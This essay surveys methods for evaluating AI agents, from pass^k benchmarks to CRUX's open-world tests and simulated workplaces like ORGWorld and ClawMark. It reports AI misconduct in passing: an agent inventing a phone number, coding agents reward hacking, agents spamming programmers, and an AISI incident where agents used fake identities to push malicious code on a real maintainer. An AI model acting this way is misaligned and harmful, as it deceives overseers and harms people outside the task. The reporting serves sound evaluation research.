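| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 (13.4%) | 476 (93.9%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 (7.5%) | 453 (89.3%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra is more consistent. It passed 231 tasks every time, while Kimi did so on only 68. But Kimi solved 116 more tasks than Astra at least once. Astra better suits a company that wants an agent to work unsupervised, while Kimi might suit one that can check each result and try again.

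### How to estimate pass^k and pass@k

The last two columns give pass^20 (success in all 20 runs), a measure that Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, and pass@20 (success in at least one). Suppose an agent makes n runs of a task and c of them succeed. To estimate its chance of succeeding k times out of k, take every possible way to pick k of the n runs and find the share in which all k were successes:

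pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs of a task, its estimated pass^3 is C(15, 3) / C(20, 3) = 455/1,140, or 39.9%, and its estimated pass@3 is 1 − 10/1,140, or 99.1%.

With 20 runs and k = 20, the first formula gives 1 for a task the agent passes every time and 0 for any other. Li, Ko and colleagues object that this tells us little about weak models on hard tasks, so they use (c/n)^k, which gives partial credit, such as 0.36 for 19 successes out of 20. This raises GPT-5.4's pass^20 from 25.25% to 30.62% on the same runs. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, matches 241 out of 507 tasks, which suggests that it comes from the first formula. The table avoids this ambiguity by counting tasks.

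If GPT-5.4 had a 65.36% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.6536²⁰, or about 0.02%. Its actual pass^20 is 25.25%, so its chances must differ greatly between tasks. Even a task with a 90% chance of success has only a 12% chance of 20 straight successes, so nearly all of the 25.25% comes from tasks that the agent almost never fails. GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks every time, failed 45 every time, and succeeded in about 61% of its runs on the other 334. Tasks passed every time account for 39% of GPT-5.4's successes and 71% of Claude Opus 5's.

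Because failures are more common for some kinds of request than others, a business can look for the kinds that the agent reliably handles and start with those. If failures were equally common for every kind, the business could only accept the risk or check everything.

### Tracing a failure to a skill

An agent's bankruptcy in Vending-Bench can have many causes, and finding the right one means reading a very long record. A narrow test can be designed so that failing a task indicates which skill the agent lacks.

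*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,032 scenarios, most of which involve everyday phone tasks. In one group, a tool works only if some setting is right. For example, the user wants to send a text message but mobile service is off, so the agent has to understand the error, turn the service on and try again. A harder version adds a low-battery mode that the agent has to turn off first. Another group requires the agent to convert what the user said into a form the tool accepts, such as turning "this Friday" into a date. In a third, a necessary tool is missing, and the agent should realise that it can't do the task. In one such scenario, GPT-4 had no way to find out the current time and made one up.

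The scoring also shows where a run went wrong. Each scenario has "milestones", which are events that must happen, and "minefields", which are events that must not happen. An agent earns partial credit for progress through the milestones, but its score drops to zero if a minefield event occurs.

It is harder to tell why an agent failed when a task needs several skills at once. Li, Ko and colleagues sorted the failed runs on ThinkingBox-Bench into four types and attributed 79.9% to tool problems, such as an error from which the agent never recovered. But their program checks for tool problems first, so a run in which the agent ignored an error and also changed the wrong record counts only as a tool problem. The figure may therefore exaggerate how often tools were the main cause. The success rates for each organisation are easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs at the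 shop but 8% at the car insurer, so it is clearly too unreliable to use for the insurer's tasks.

Errors by the simulated user can also cause an agent to fail. Two language models checked 19,390 replies from the simulated users and flagged 6.3% as containing an invented or contradictory fact that could affect the task or mislead the agent. People who reviewed a sample agreed with only about half of the flags, so the true rate is probably nearer 3%.

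### What a large number of tasks adds

With 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5's average score has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which is roughly how much the score would typically vary if the designers had written a different set of similar tasks. Its 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 is therefore too small to show a real difference, but its 8.2-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is large enough.

Adding tasks improves this precision much more than adding runs does. If Opus 5 had attempted each task only once, the standard error would have been about 2.1 points, so the other 19 runs barely reduced it. Those extra runs are useful for measuring reliability. The standard error is much larger on a small test, at about 7 points for a score near 50% on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with one run each.

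In this sense, Vending-Bench is a test with one task. Running it more times gives a better estimate of a model's average balance but doesn't show how the model would do in a different business.

### Anyone can run the test again

Microsoft published the ThinkingBox program, the tasks and the simulated services. Each run starts with its own isolated copy of the same records, so earlier runs can't affect it. *T1-Bench* (2026), another test with a simulated customer, uses fixed data and working tools for the same reason. Two months after the release of Microsoft's test, other researchers reported experiments on it in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026). That paper lists 516 tasks instead of 507, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's.

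Publishing everything doesn't guarantee that scores stay the same. GPT-5.4's average was the same in the August and November results, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 37.91% to 32.09%. Over 10,140 runs, chance alone would rarely shift an average by more than a point, so something else must have changed, perhaps the model's settings or the service that ran it. A fixed simulation at least rules out the changes that affect tests on live websites.

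### Donoho's argument for shared tests

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho credits shared tests with much of the progress in AI. He describes a "common task framework" with three parts: a public training dataset, competitors who all work on the same problem, and an automatic referee that scores their entries on hidden data. He calls this framework, together with a culture of predictive modeling, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

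Donoho (2023) extends the argument in *Data Science at the Singularity*, saying that progress is fastest when researchers share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete on a public leaderboard. Netflix's $1 million contest had data and a leaderboard, but the teams didn't have to share code, so others couldn't build directly on the best methods. When researchers share data and code but have no leaderboard, they have no agreed measure of improvement. With all three, thousands of people can each copy the best method within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score goes up, which produces rapid gains.

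Donoho even says that another technology could have produced many of the same advances if deep learning had not taken off. Nobody can test that, and he acknowledges that the industry also spent billions of dollars on deep learning. The more modest claim, that shared tests help scattered researchers build on each other's work, is convincing. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who want more testing in the real world, accept that such testing gives up the standardisation that made benchmarks so successful. But Donoho's argument supports any test with public data, public code and an agreed score, not just narrow tests, and a simulated business could meet those conditions too.

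Kapoor and colleagues also see a danger in the same process, because a task precise enough to score automatically is precise enough to train on. For example, Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on 187 other ThinkingBox tasks. Its success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, above GPT-6 Astra's. Donoho would see this as the system working as intended, but we can't tell from the score whether the model got better at office work in general or only in ThinkingBox.

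### Work that agents already do

Companies already use agents to fix bugs and answer customers, so these tests are closer to agents' actual jobs than a vending-machine simulation is. SWE-bench uses real bug reports whose fixes were adopted by the software projects. ThinkingBox-Bench draws on confidential records of real support cases, although Li, Ko and colleagues invented all the names and data and don't claim that their mix of tasks is typical.

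Requiring one correct answer makes these tests less like real work. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find and remove ambiguities, and Li, Ko and colleagues excluded cases in which company policy supported more than one outcome. As a result, neither test includes the judgment calls that take up much of a human employee's time. The simulated customers in ThinkingBox also never change their minds, misremember a detail or lose patience. Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

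### The objection that averages hide unreliability

Two agents with the same 90% success rate can fail in different ways. One might always fail on the same kind of request, while the other fails unpredictably. Their mistakes can also differ in severity, from harmless errors to deleting a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single average hides these differences. The differences matter most when an agent works alone, since nobody catches its errors before they take effect.

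A team at Princeton University measured four aspects of reliability: whether an agent gets the same result each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes (robustness), whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 tasks in GAIA, which involve searching the web and working with files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier check had cleared of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

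Over those two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents usually recovered when a tool failed, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer, on average, to their actual accuracy, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The newest models rarely committed serious violations of the airline's rules.

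The finding on consistency depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five, its consistency therefore falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the agent has improved. This definition separates reliability from ability, as Rabanser and colleagues intended. But when models are starting to solve tasks they used to fail, flat consistency can hide improvement. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

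The study is a good criticism of reporting one average from one run, but it isn't a reason to abandon narrow tests. The Princeton team used narrow tests to measure consistency, because that requires an agent to attempt exactly the same task again from the same starting point. Their first recommendation is that benchmarks repeat each task and vary the wording and the environment. ThinkingBox-Bench already repeats each task 20 times, and the simulated customer's phrasing varies a little between runs, but it doesn't deliberately add tool failures or change data formats.

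A small number of repeated runs also gives only a rough estimate of an agent's failure rate. An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate of up to about 14% on that task, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A company whose agent handles thousands of bookings a week would need evidence on that scale, and a simulation makes it possible to do that many runs.

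## The case for testing agents in real settings

A simulation can repeat one hotel booking thousands of times, but it contains only the guests, rules and mishaps that its designers thought of. Some researchers therefore give agents a few long tasks in the real world and study each run closely. In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers from universities, companies, government and non-profits, published the general case for such tests and started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run them regularly.

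### Errors in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark score can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Scores overstate ability partly because some leading platforms for testing agents, such as Harbor, are also used to train them, so a model may have practised on tasks very similar to those in its test. Kapoor and colleagues add that optimizing for a score can make a model less useful. For example, a model that always guesses scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions, but guessing is harmful when a doctor has to act on the answer.

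When tests understate an agent's abilities, cost is part of the reason. Some abilities show up only when an agent has a large budget, which would be too expensive to provide across hundreds of tasks. The first CRUX experiment cost about $1,000. At that price, each model's 10,140 runs on ThinkingBox-Bench would have cost about $10 million. With only one task, a person can also step in when a CAPTCHA blocks the agent.

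With this help, a CRUX experiment is meant to find the most an agent can do when it has plenty of money and someone to clear incidental obstacles, while a benchmark estimates how often an agent succeeds on average. A hotel deciding whether to let an agent handle its bookings needs the average, but the upper limit is more useful to someone preparing for what ordinary users' agents may do next year.

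Kapoor and colleagues put their method at the end of a five-level scale. They argue that as models master the simpler tests, evaluators need the more laborious ones.

| Level | Examples | A main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Question-and-answer benchmarks | MMLU, GPQA | People rarely ask models multiple-choice questions |
| 2. Open-ended chat benchmarks | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | The exchanges are short |
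| 3. Outcome-only agent benchmarks | SWE-bench, WebArena | The score shows whether the agent finished the task, not how |
| 4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time horizon tests | The tasks are still predefined and cut off from the real world |
| 5. Open-world evaluations | Project Vend, CRUX | Nobody can repeat the test exactly |

The same tasks can belong to different levels depending on who grades them. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long office tasks, for experts to grade by hand, which makes it resemble level 5. But many published GDPval results come from a version that a language model grades, and that version belongs on level 3.

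Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) makes a related complaint. Yao, who also led the work on τ-bench, pointed out that AI had beaten world champions at chess and most people at bar exams, yet had hardly changed the economy. Yao calls this the "utility problem" and blames tests whose conditions differ from those of real work. In most tests, an agent gets its instructions at the start and works alone to the end, whereas a customer service worker has to keep talking to the customer. Tests also treat tasks as independent. A software engineer gets better at fixing a project's bugs as she gets to know its code, but a benchmark makes the agent start afresh on each bug, so it doesn't measure learning on the job.

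Moving a test into the real world doesn't automatically solve either problem. τ-bench, which Yao cites as a response to the first, is a simulation. In the first CRUX experiment, an agent published one app, which is no evidence of whether it would do better with a second.

### An app for breathing exercises

CRUX tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many tests measure whether agents can write software, but this one focused more on the publishing process. The agent had to set up the certificates that identify an app's developer, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, answer Apple's compliance questions and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers.

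The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that supports long tasks. It had full control of a virtual Mac, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of people's time and $50. The team stopped two dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The team told the agent that this was a test and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

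The agent took 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, which MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) identifies as Breathe Easy. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost $991, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had decided, at first every five minutes. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to helper agents that didn't carry its whole history and began keeping shorter notes, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

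People had to step in five times, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute only one of these interventions to the agent, which could not find login details that the team had given it earlier. It then recovered by finding a stored access key. Apple's rules caused most of the others. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on the dialog that approves a login, so a person had to click. OpenClaw also crashed once and needed a manual restart. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that attributing the crash to the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgment call.

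The team later found another error in the logs. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent made up a number instead of asking for one. The instructions may have encouraged this by penalising requests for help. A pass-or-fail score would not have revealed this error, because Apple approved the app anyway. Apple also let through a sound switch that does nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors, so its approval is weak evidence of quality. The reviewers raised no objections, so nobody saw how the agent would handle a rejection.

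The experiment easily meets four of Kapoor and colleagues' five criteria for an open-world evaluation. Apple's store is a live service, there was a single task, people could help with incidental obstacles, and the team relied heavily on the logs. The fifth criterion is that the task should take a person days or weeks. The experiment fits this less well because the agent spent almost all of the ten days waiting.

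### Two research questions

CRUX next tried a task with much stricter judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. They call this a "shadow evaluation". The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

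Conference acceptance is an unreliable test of AI-written papers, even when reviewers aren't told that an AI wrote them, because reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

One of the two questions was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments, and access to the open web.

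The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only fault they couldn't fix was a bug in OpenClaw. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with ideas that the reviewers found reasonable, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. The first agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The second tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. With more than four days left, it committed to writing a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called drawing that conclusion from a few failed attempts "highly non-scientific".

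The agents also had AI tools that could review their drafts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Because neither agent wrote a good paper, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the tool recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. They therefore can't conclude that AI is better at judging research than at doing it.

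Twelve of the co-authors made predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the log analysis found no significant reward hacking. The experiment was worth running because even people who study agents for a living mispredicted how these agents would behave.

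One objection is that the reviewers were not neutral, since they had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team also acknowledge, in AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. Kirgis and colleagues describe that position as doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These are good reasons to want other judges, but several of the failures don't depend on the reviewers' judgment. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the unspent credits are a matter of record.

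The choice of model and scaffold is a bigger concern. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Like the earlier agent, this one ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new, though it used a real dataset instead of relying mainly on artificial changes to data. It had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

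Kirgis and colleagues contrast these failures with the successful app and suggest that agents can handle engineering but struggle with some kinds of open-ended research. This is plausible, and the logs support it, but the two experiments also had very different standards for success. Apple accepted an app with a switch that didn't work, while a NeurIPS paper has to contribute something new.

### A compiler and a village

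Other groups had run similar experiments before CRUX. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000 in model fees, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed out that the compiler failed to compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra set-up.

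Kapoor and colleagues think both sides were partly right and the problem was an unclear target. The compiler is impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators specify in advance what success would show.

AI Village, run by AI Digest, has less well-defined goals. According to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, its agents raised $2,000 for charity in their first season and later organised an event in a park that 23 people attended. According to a later report, more capable agents raised less money, and having human donors helps. Money raised is a poor measure of the agents' progress if it depends so much on who gives.

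### What a single run can show

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method, including the small number of runs. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could be as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. With two papers rejected, the true rate could still be as high as 78%. Reading the logs can show whether a failure was a near miss. Neither of the agents' papers was a near miss, and the same mistakes appeared in both runs, which is stronger evidence than the number of rejections alone.

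With so few runs, luck can affect the results more than the choice of model does, so Kapoor and colleagues say that such tests can't fairly rank agents. The internet also changes between tests. An agent that attempts the app task next year could find CRUX's published account of how the first agent did it.

Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. In one experiment, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed and resorted to reward hacking when left alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. How much credit the agent deserves depends on what the people told it, so evaluators need a record of every intervention.

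The logs are often too long for anyone to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues say they can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. At a normal reading speed, 100 million tokens would take a person about 5,000 hours. The research study's team spent over a hundred hours on its logs. Software can search the rest, but it may miss things. CRUX publishes its logs where it can, which at least lets others examine them.

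### Do these tests give early warning?

Kapoor and colleagues mainly argue that their method reveals abilities before they become widespread, which gives institutions time to prepare. They told Apple about the app four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon build and submit apps the same way on a large scale. This worry is reasonable, since someone who had already set up the system could build and submit 1,000 apps for about $25,000, plus the cost of checking on them.

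One approved app doesn't show that agents could publish thousands. A person had to create the developer account, approve logins and authorise the release, and Apple might notice many similar apps. The warning may also have come late, as Kapoor and colleagues mention signs that Apple's reviews were already slowing, possibly because so many developers had started using coding agents.

CRUX is too new for anyone to judge whether such tests give early warning in general. That would require counting how many of the abilities the tests revealed became common, how soon they did, and how many others became common without any test revealing them.

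A success can prove that something is possible, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since a newer model, a better scaffold or a second attempt might succeed. Kirgis and colleagues present their result as early evidence and plan to repeat the study with newer models and more papers. The two rejections are not enough to conclude that automated research is years away.

### People who never agreed to take part

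Mistakes in Vending-Bench affect only simulated suppliers, but agents in a live test can bother or harm real people. In December 2025, the organisers of AI Village asked its agents to perform random acts of kindness. According to AI Village's summary, quoted by the software news site It's FOSS, the agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. Gizmodo reported that Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received a message of "deep gratitude" from Claude Opus 4.5 on Christmas Day and responded furiously. After other programmers complained, the agents began designing an opt-in system.

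A much more serious case followed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters and given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access to take 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs.

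In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and another person, who suspected the code was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. Those people had not agreed to act as safeguards in a government experiment.

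This test used a simulated network, so a simulation protects outsiders only if the agent cannot get out of it. AISI also found that some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. The activity started on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

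CRUX took more care. Its agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, the team checked on it once a day, and Apple's rules required a person to approve the app's release. A daily check is too slow to stop an email, though, and it didn't catch the invented phone number. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend a second agent that watches the first in real time. Even then, the experiment would take up the time of Apple reviewers who hadn't agreed to join it. ClawBench avoids this by intercepting the final request before it reaches the website. But if CRUX had intercepted its agent's submission, nobody would have learned whether Apple would approve the app.

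## The case for simulated workplaces with checkable outcomes

A simulated company can include an approval step like Apple's without taking up a real reviewer's time. Designers build the company in software, with e-mail, files, rules and colleagues, and give the agent a job there for a day or longer. The agent has to work out what needs doing, as in an open-ended simulation. At the end, a program checks a list of things that should and should not have happened, as in a narrow test. Supporters of this compromise want the variety of a real job and a score that anyone can check.

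### A nine-hour day in ORGWorld

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether an agent can get through a full working day without supervision. The agent works one nine-hour day at each of 56 simulated companies. Each company has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook, which runs to 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

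Each day combines routine duties with a project that involves several departments. Only colleagues can complete the parts of the project, so the agent has to get each part from the right person, in the right order, while new events keep arriving. For example, if the project is to open a branch office, the legal department has to approve the lease before finance can release the deposit. While the agent waits for legal, an urgent refund request comes in. The agent should handle the refund according to the handbook and then remember to return to the lease.

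Programs check the business results, the deadlines and a list of prohibited actions. The agent solves a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. If it opens the branch on time but pays the refund without a required approval, it fails the day.

Of 18 models, Claude Fable 5.2 did best, solving 69.6% of the days, and Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 55.4%. Thirteen models solved fewer than 20%. With 56 days, the top two scores each have a margin of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points, so Fable's lead over Gemini might be luck, but its lead over the 13 weakest models can't be. The order of the top two reversed on Vending-Bench 2, where Gemini earned 71% more than Fable.

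ORGWorld's simulated colleagues are simpler than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rival simulated workplace, reports that they follow prewritten scripts. It also classifies ORGWorld as covering one occupation, with no colleague whose aims conflict with the agent's. Scripts make the days more repeatable, but a scripted colleague can't bargain or respond to an argument the designers didn't expect.

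### From TheAgentCompany to ClawMark

In December 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an early test of this kind, *TheAgentCompany*, which simulates a software firm with internal websites, code repositories, a chat program and colleagues played by language models. Its tasks cover software engineering, project management, finance and human resources. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24% of them. Some failures were very basic. Warehouse Automation's *Worst Employees You'll Never Hire* describes an agent that couldn't get the information it needed from a website because it didn't work out how to close a pop-up.

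In TheAgentCompany, the firm changes mainly in response to the agent. *ClawMark* (2026) adds changes that the agent did not cause. Each of its 100 tasks lasts two to six simulated working days, and the agent has e-mail, a calendar, files, a spreadsheet and a knowledge base. Between days, the test program alters some of these, announcing some changes in the agent's morning message and making others without notice.

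In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for ¥1.2 million of fire damage. While it works, a warehouse sensor log appears and someone overwrites the table of rates, both without announcement. An agent that relies on the rates it read earlier will get the payment wrong. The agent also must not approve or reject the claim before the fire department's final report arrives.

On the 73 tasks that last exactly three days, six of seven models scored lower on the second day, after the first outside changes, than on the first. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.6 to 69.0 out of 100. Each day has its own checks, and the second day's may be harder, which would explain part of the drop. The breakdown by type of check is better evidence that unexpected changes are the problem. Agents failed 56.5% of the checks on whether they had noticed a silent change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. They also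 failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had entered their results in the right system, so an agent could reach the right answer and never record it.

### Partial credit and perfect days

ClawMark has 1,537 checks, all of them programs that inspect the records after the agent has acted. They produce two scores for each task:

partial score = total weight of the checks passed / total weight of all checks

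strict success = 1 if the agent passes every check, otherwise 0

An agent's average partial score can be much higher than its chance of a perfect day. Suppose a day consists of ten equally important duties and the agent has a 95% chance of doing each one correctly. Its partial score averages 95%, but if its failures are independent, its chance of a perfect day is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 duties, that chance falls to about 36%.

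An agent with ten daily duties and an average partial score of 95% can have anywhere from 50% to 95% perfect days, depending on whether its failures occur together. If it fails all ten duties on the same few days, 95% of its days are perfect. If it never fails more than one duty in a day, half of its days contain a failure, so neither score can be calculated from the other.

In *SWE-CoWork*, Xuan (2026) found an especially wide gap between partial and full completion when coding agents worked with 26 colleagues in a simulated engineering organisation. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. The table compares partial-credit and full-completion scores on three benchmarks, which each define partial credit differently.

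| Benchmark | Model | Partial credit | Strict success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TheAgentCompany* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 24% |
| *ClawMark* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 14% |
| *ClawMark* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 20% |
| *ClawMark* | GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 9% |
| SWE-CoWork (Xuan) | Two leading models | About 63% | Under 8% |

A ClawMark task has 15.4 checks on average. If Sonnet 4.6 passed each check independently about 76% of the time, it would pass every check on only a few percent of tasks. It did so on 14%, which means its failures cluster in certain tasks. Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Sonnet despite a slightly lower partial score, presumably because its failures were more concentrated. But each model attempted each task only once, and the difference of six tasks in 100 could be chance.

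Strict scoring also makes differences between models look larger. If an ORGWorld day had ten equally hard, independent duties, Fable 5.2's 69.6% would mean it did each duty correctly 96% of the time, and a model that solved 20% of the days would still do each one correctly 85% of the time. An agent with a low strict score might therefore still be useful to someone who checks its work.

### Many tasks at once

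Employees rarely finish one task before the next arrives. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* combined up to 46 office tasks in one six-hour session. As the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46, the share that ordinary computer-using agents completed fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. Microsoft gives four reasons for the drop: the agent's context fills up, details of one task interfere with another, tasks depend on each other in complicated ways, and the agent has to keep deciding what to do next.

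The agents got more done in total under the heavier load, since 16.7% of 12 tasks is two and 8.7% of 46 is four. Some of the fall in the completion rate may therefore reflect a lack of time rather than confusion. The lower percentage is still the relevant one for an employer who needs all 46 tasks done, and a test that gives the agent one task at a time wouldn't show this drop.

Whether a missed deadline shows poor judgment depends on how the simulated clock works. In CoworkerBench, each model turn takes 30 simulated seconds, however long the computer really needs. Other designers count the model's actual response time against the working day, so an agent with a slow server would look like a bad planner. Barres and colleagues cite a result from one such test, Gaia2, in which removing this delay raised one model's score on time-sensitive tasks from 0% to 34.4%.

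### Things that aren't the agent's to decide

ORGWorld's rule against prohibited actions covers failures that a measure of completed work can miss. CoworkerBench has 100 tasks built around such failures. The tasks span 60 occupations, and language models play the colleagues. In one task, the agent is a television station's programming director. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent has to update the schedule and tell everyone affected, but it must not offer the show's advertiser another slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing.

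GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, did this task three times. It passed all 12 checks once and made an unapproved offer in the other two runs. In one of those, the offer was its only mistake, so a score that weighted each check equally would have been 92%. But the offer had already reached the customer, and a later correction couldn't undo that. This is the best argument for strict scoring, since some errors cancel the value of everything the agent did right.

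Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that Barres and colleagues classify as technical, such as getting a figure right. They passed 69.7% of the checks that depend on the agent's relationship to other people. Within that group, they passed only 61.3% of the checks on confidentiality and fairness. With more reasoning, agents failed to do required things 30% less often, but did forbidden things only 10% less often. Astra solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three runs and 50% in all three.

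Graders might have missed these failures without written checks. Barres and colleagues showed five models the records of workdays and asked whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the models rejected fewer than 40% of the days that had failed the checks. On the advertiser task, they rated both failed days as handled well every time, and many of their explanations described the unapproved offer as correct.

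Strict scoring can also be harsher than a human employer would be. Professionals who took the agent's place and worked alone passed every check on only 6.2% of workdays. Their task was made harder by an unfamiliar company and a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. Still, a strict failure doesn't mean that a person would have done better. Barres and colleagues found no human scores in the other benchmarks they compared closely with theirs, including ORGWorld, so there is no human score to compare with ORGWorld's 69.6%.

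### Good work that the checks reject

Real problems often have more than one good solution, but designers can write checks only for results they have thought of. If the legal department refuses to approve the lease for a branch office, one sensible employee might renegotiate it and another might find a different building. A program that checks for a signed lease at the original address would fail the second employee.

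ORGWorld's solvability checks help rule out impossible days, but they don't show that every reasonable solution passes. Barres and colleagues go further by listing, for each check, examples of what it should accept and reject. Before they use a task, they run a model solution, which has to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong versions, each of which has to fail the checks written to catch it. Of all the checks, 92.8% reject at least one wrong version. This protects well against passing bad work but less well against failing good work, because one model solution can't represent all the others.

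Strict scoring makes this problem more serious because a single unfair check is enough to fail an agent that did the whole day's work correctly. A quality-control team judged the CoworkerBench checks fair in 501 of 562 ratings (89%). If 11% of checks were unfair and spread at random, nearly half of the tasks would have at least one, given between five and six checks per task. Barres and colleagues corrected the problems that reviewers found, but without such a review, a benchmark's own faults could easily be counted as agents' failures.

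ClawMark accepted a task only if its checks gave identical results when run twice on the same records. This rules out random grading but not badly written checks, so a separate agent also reviewed runs by two models for unclear instructions and checks that depended on exact wording.

### The price of a company

Building a simulated workplace takes a lot of work. *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, for example, has 164 database tables and 512 tools. These must all work together, or an agent may fail because of a fault in the simulated company's software.

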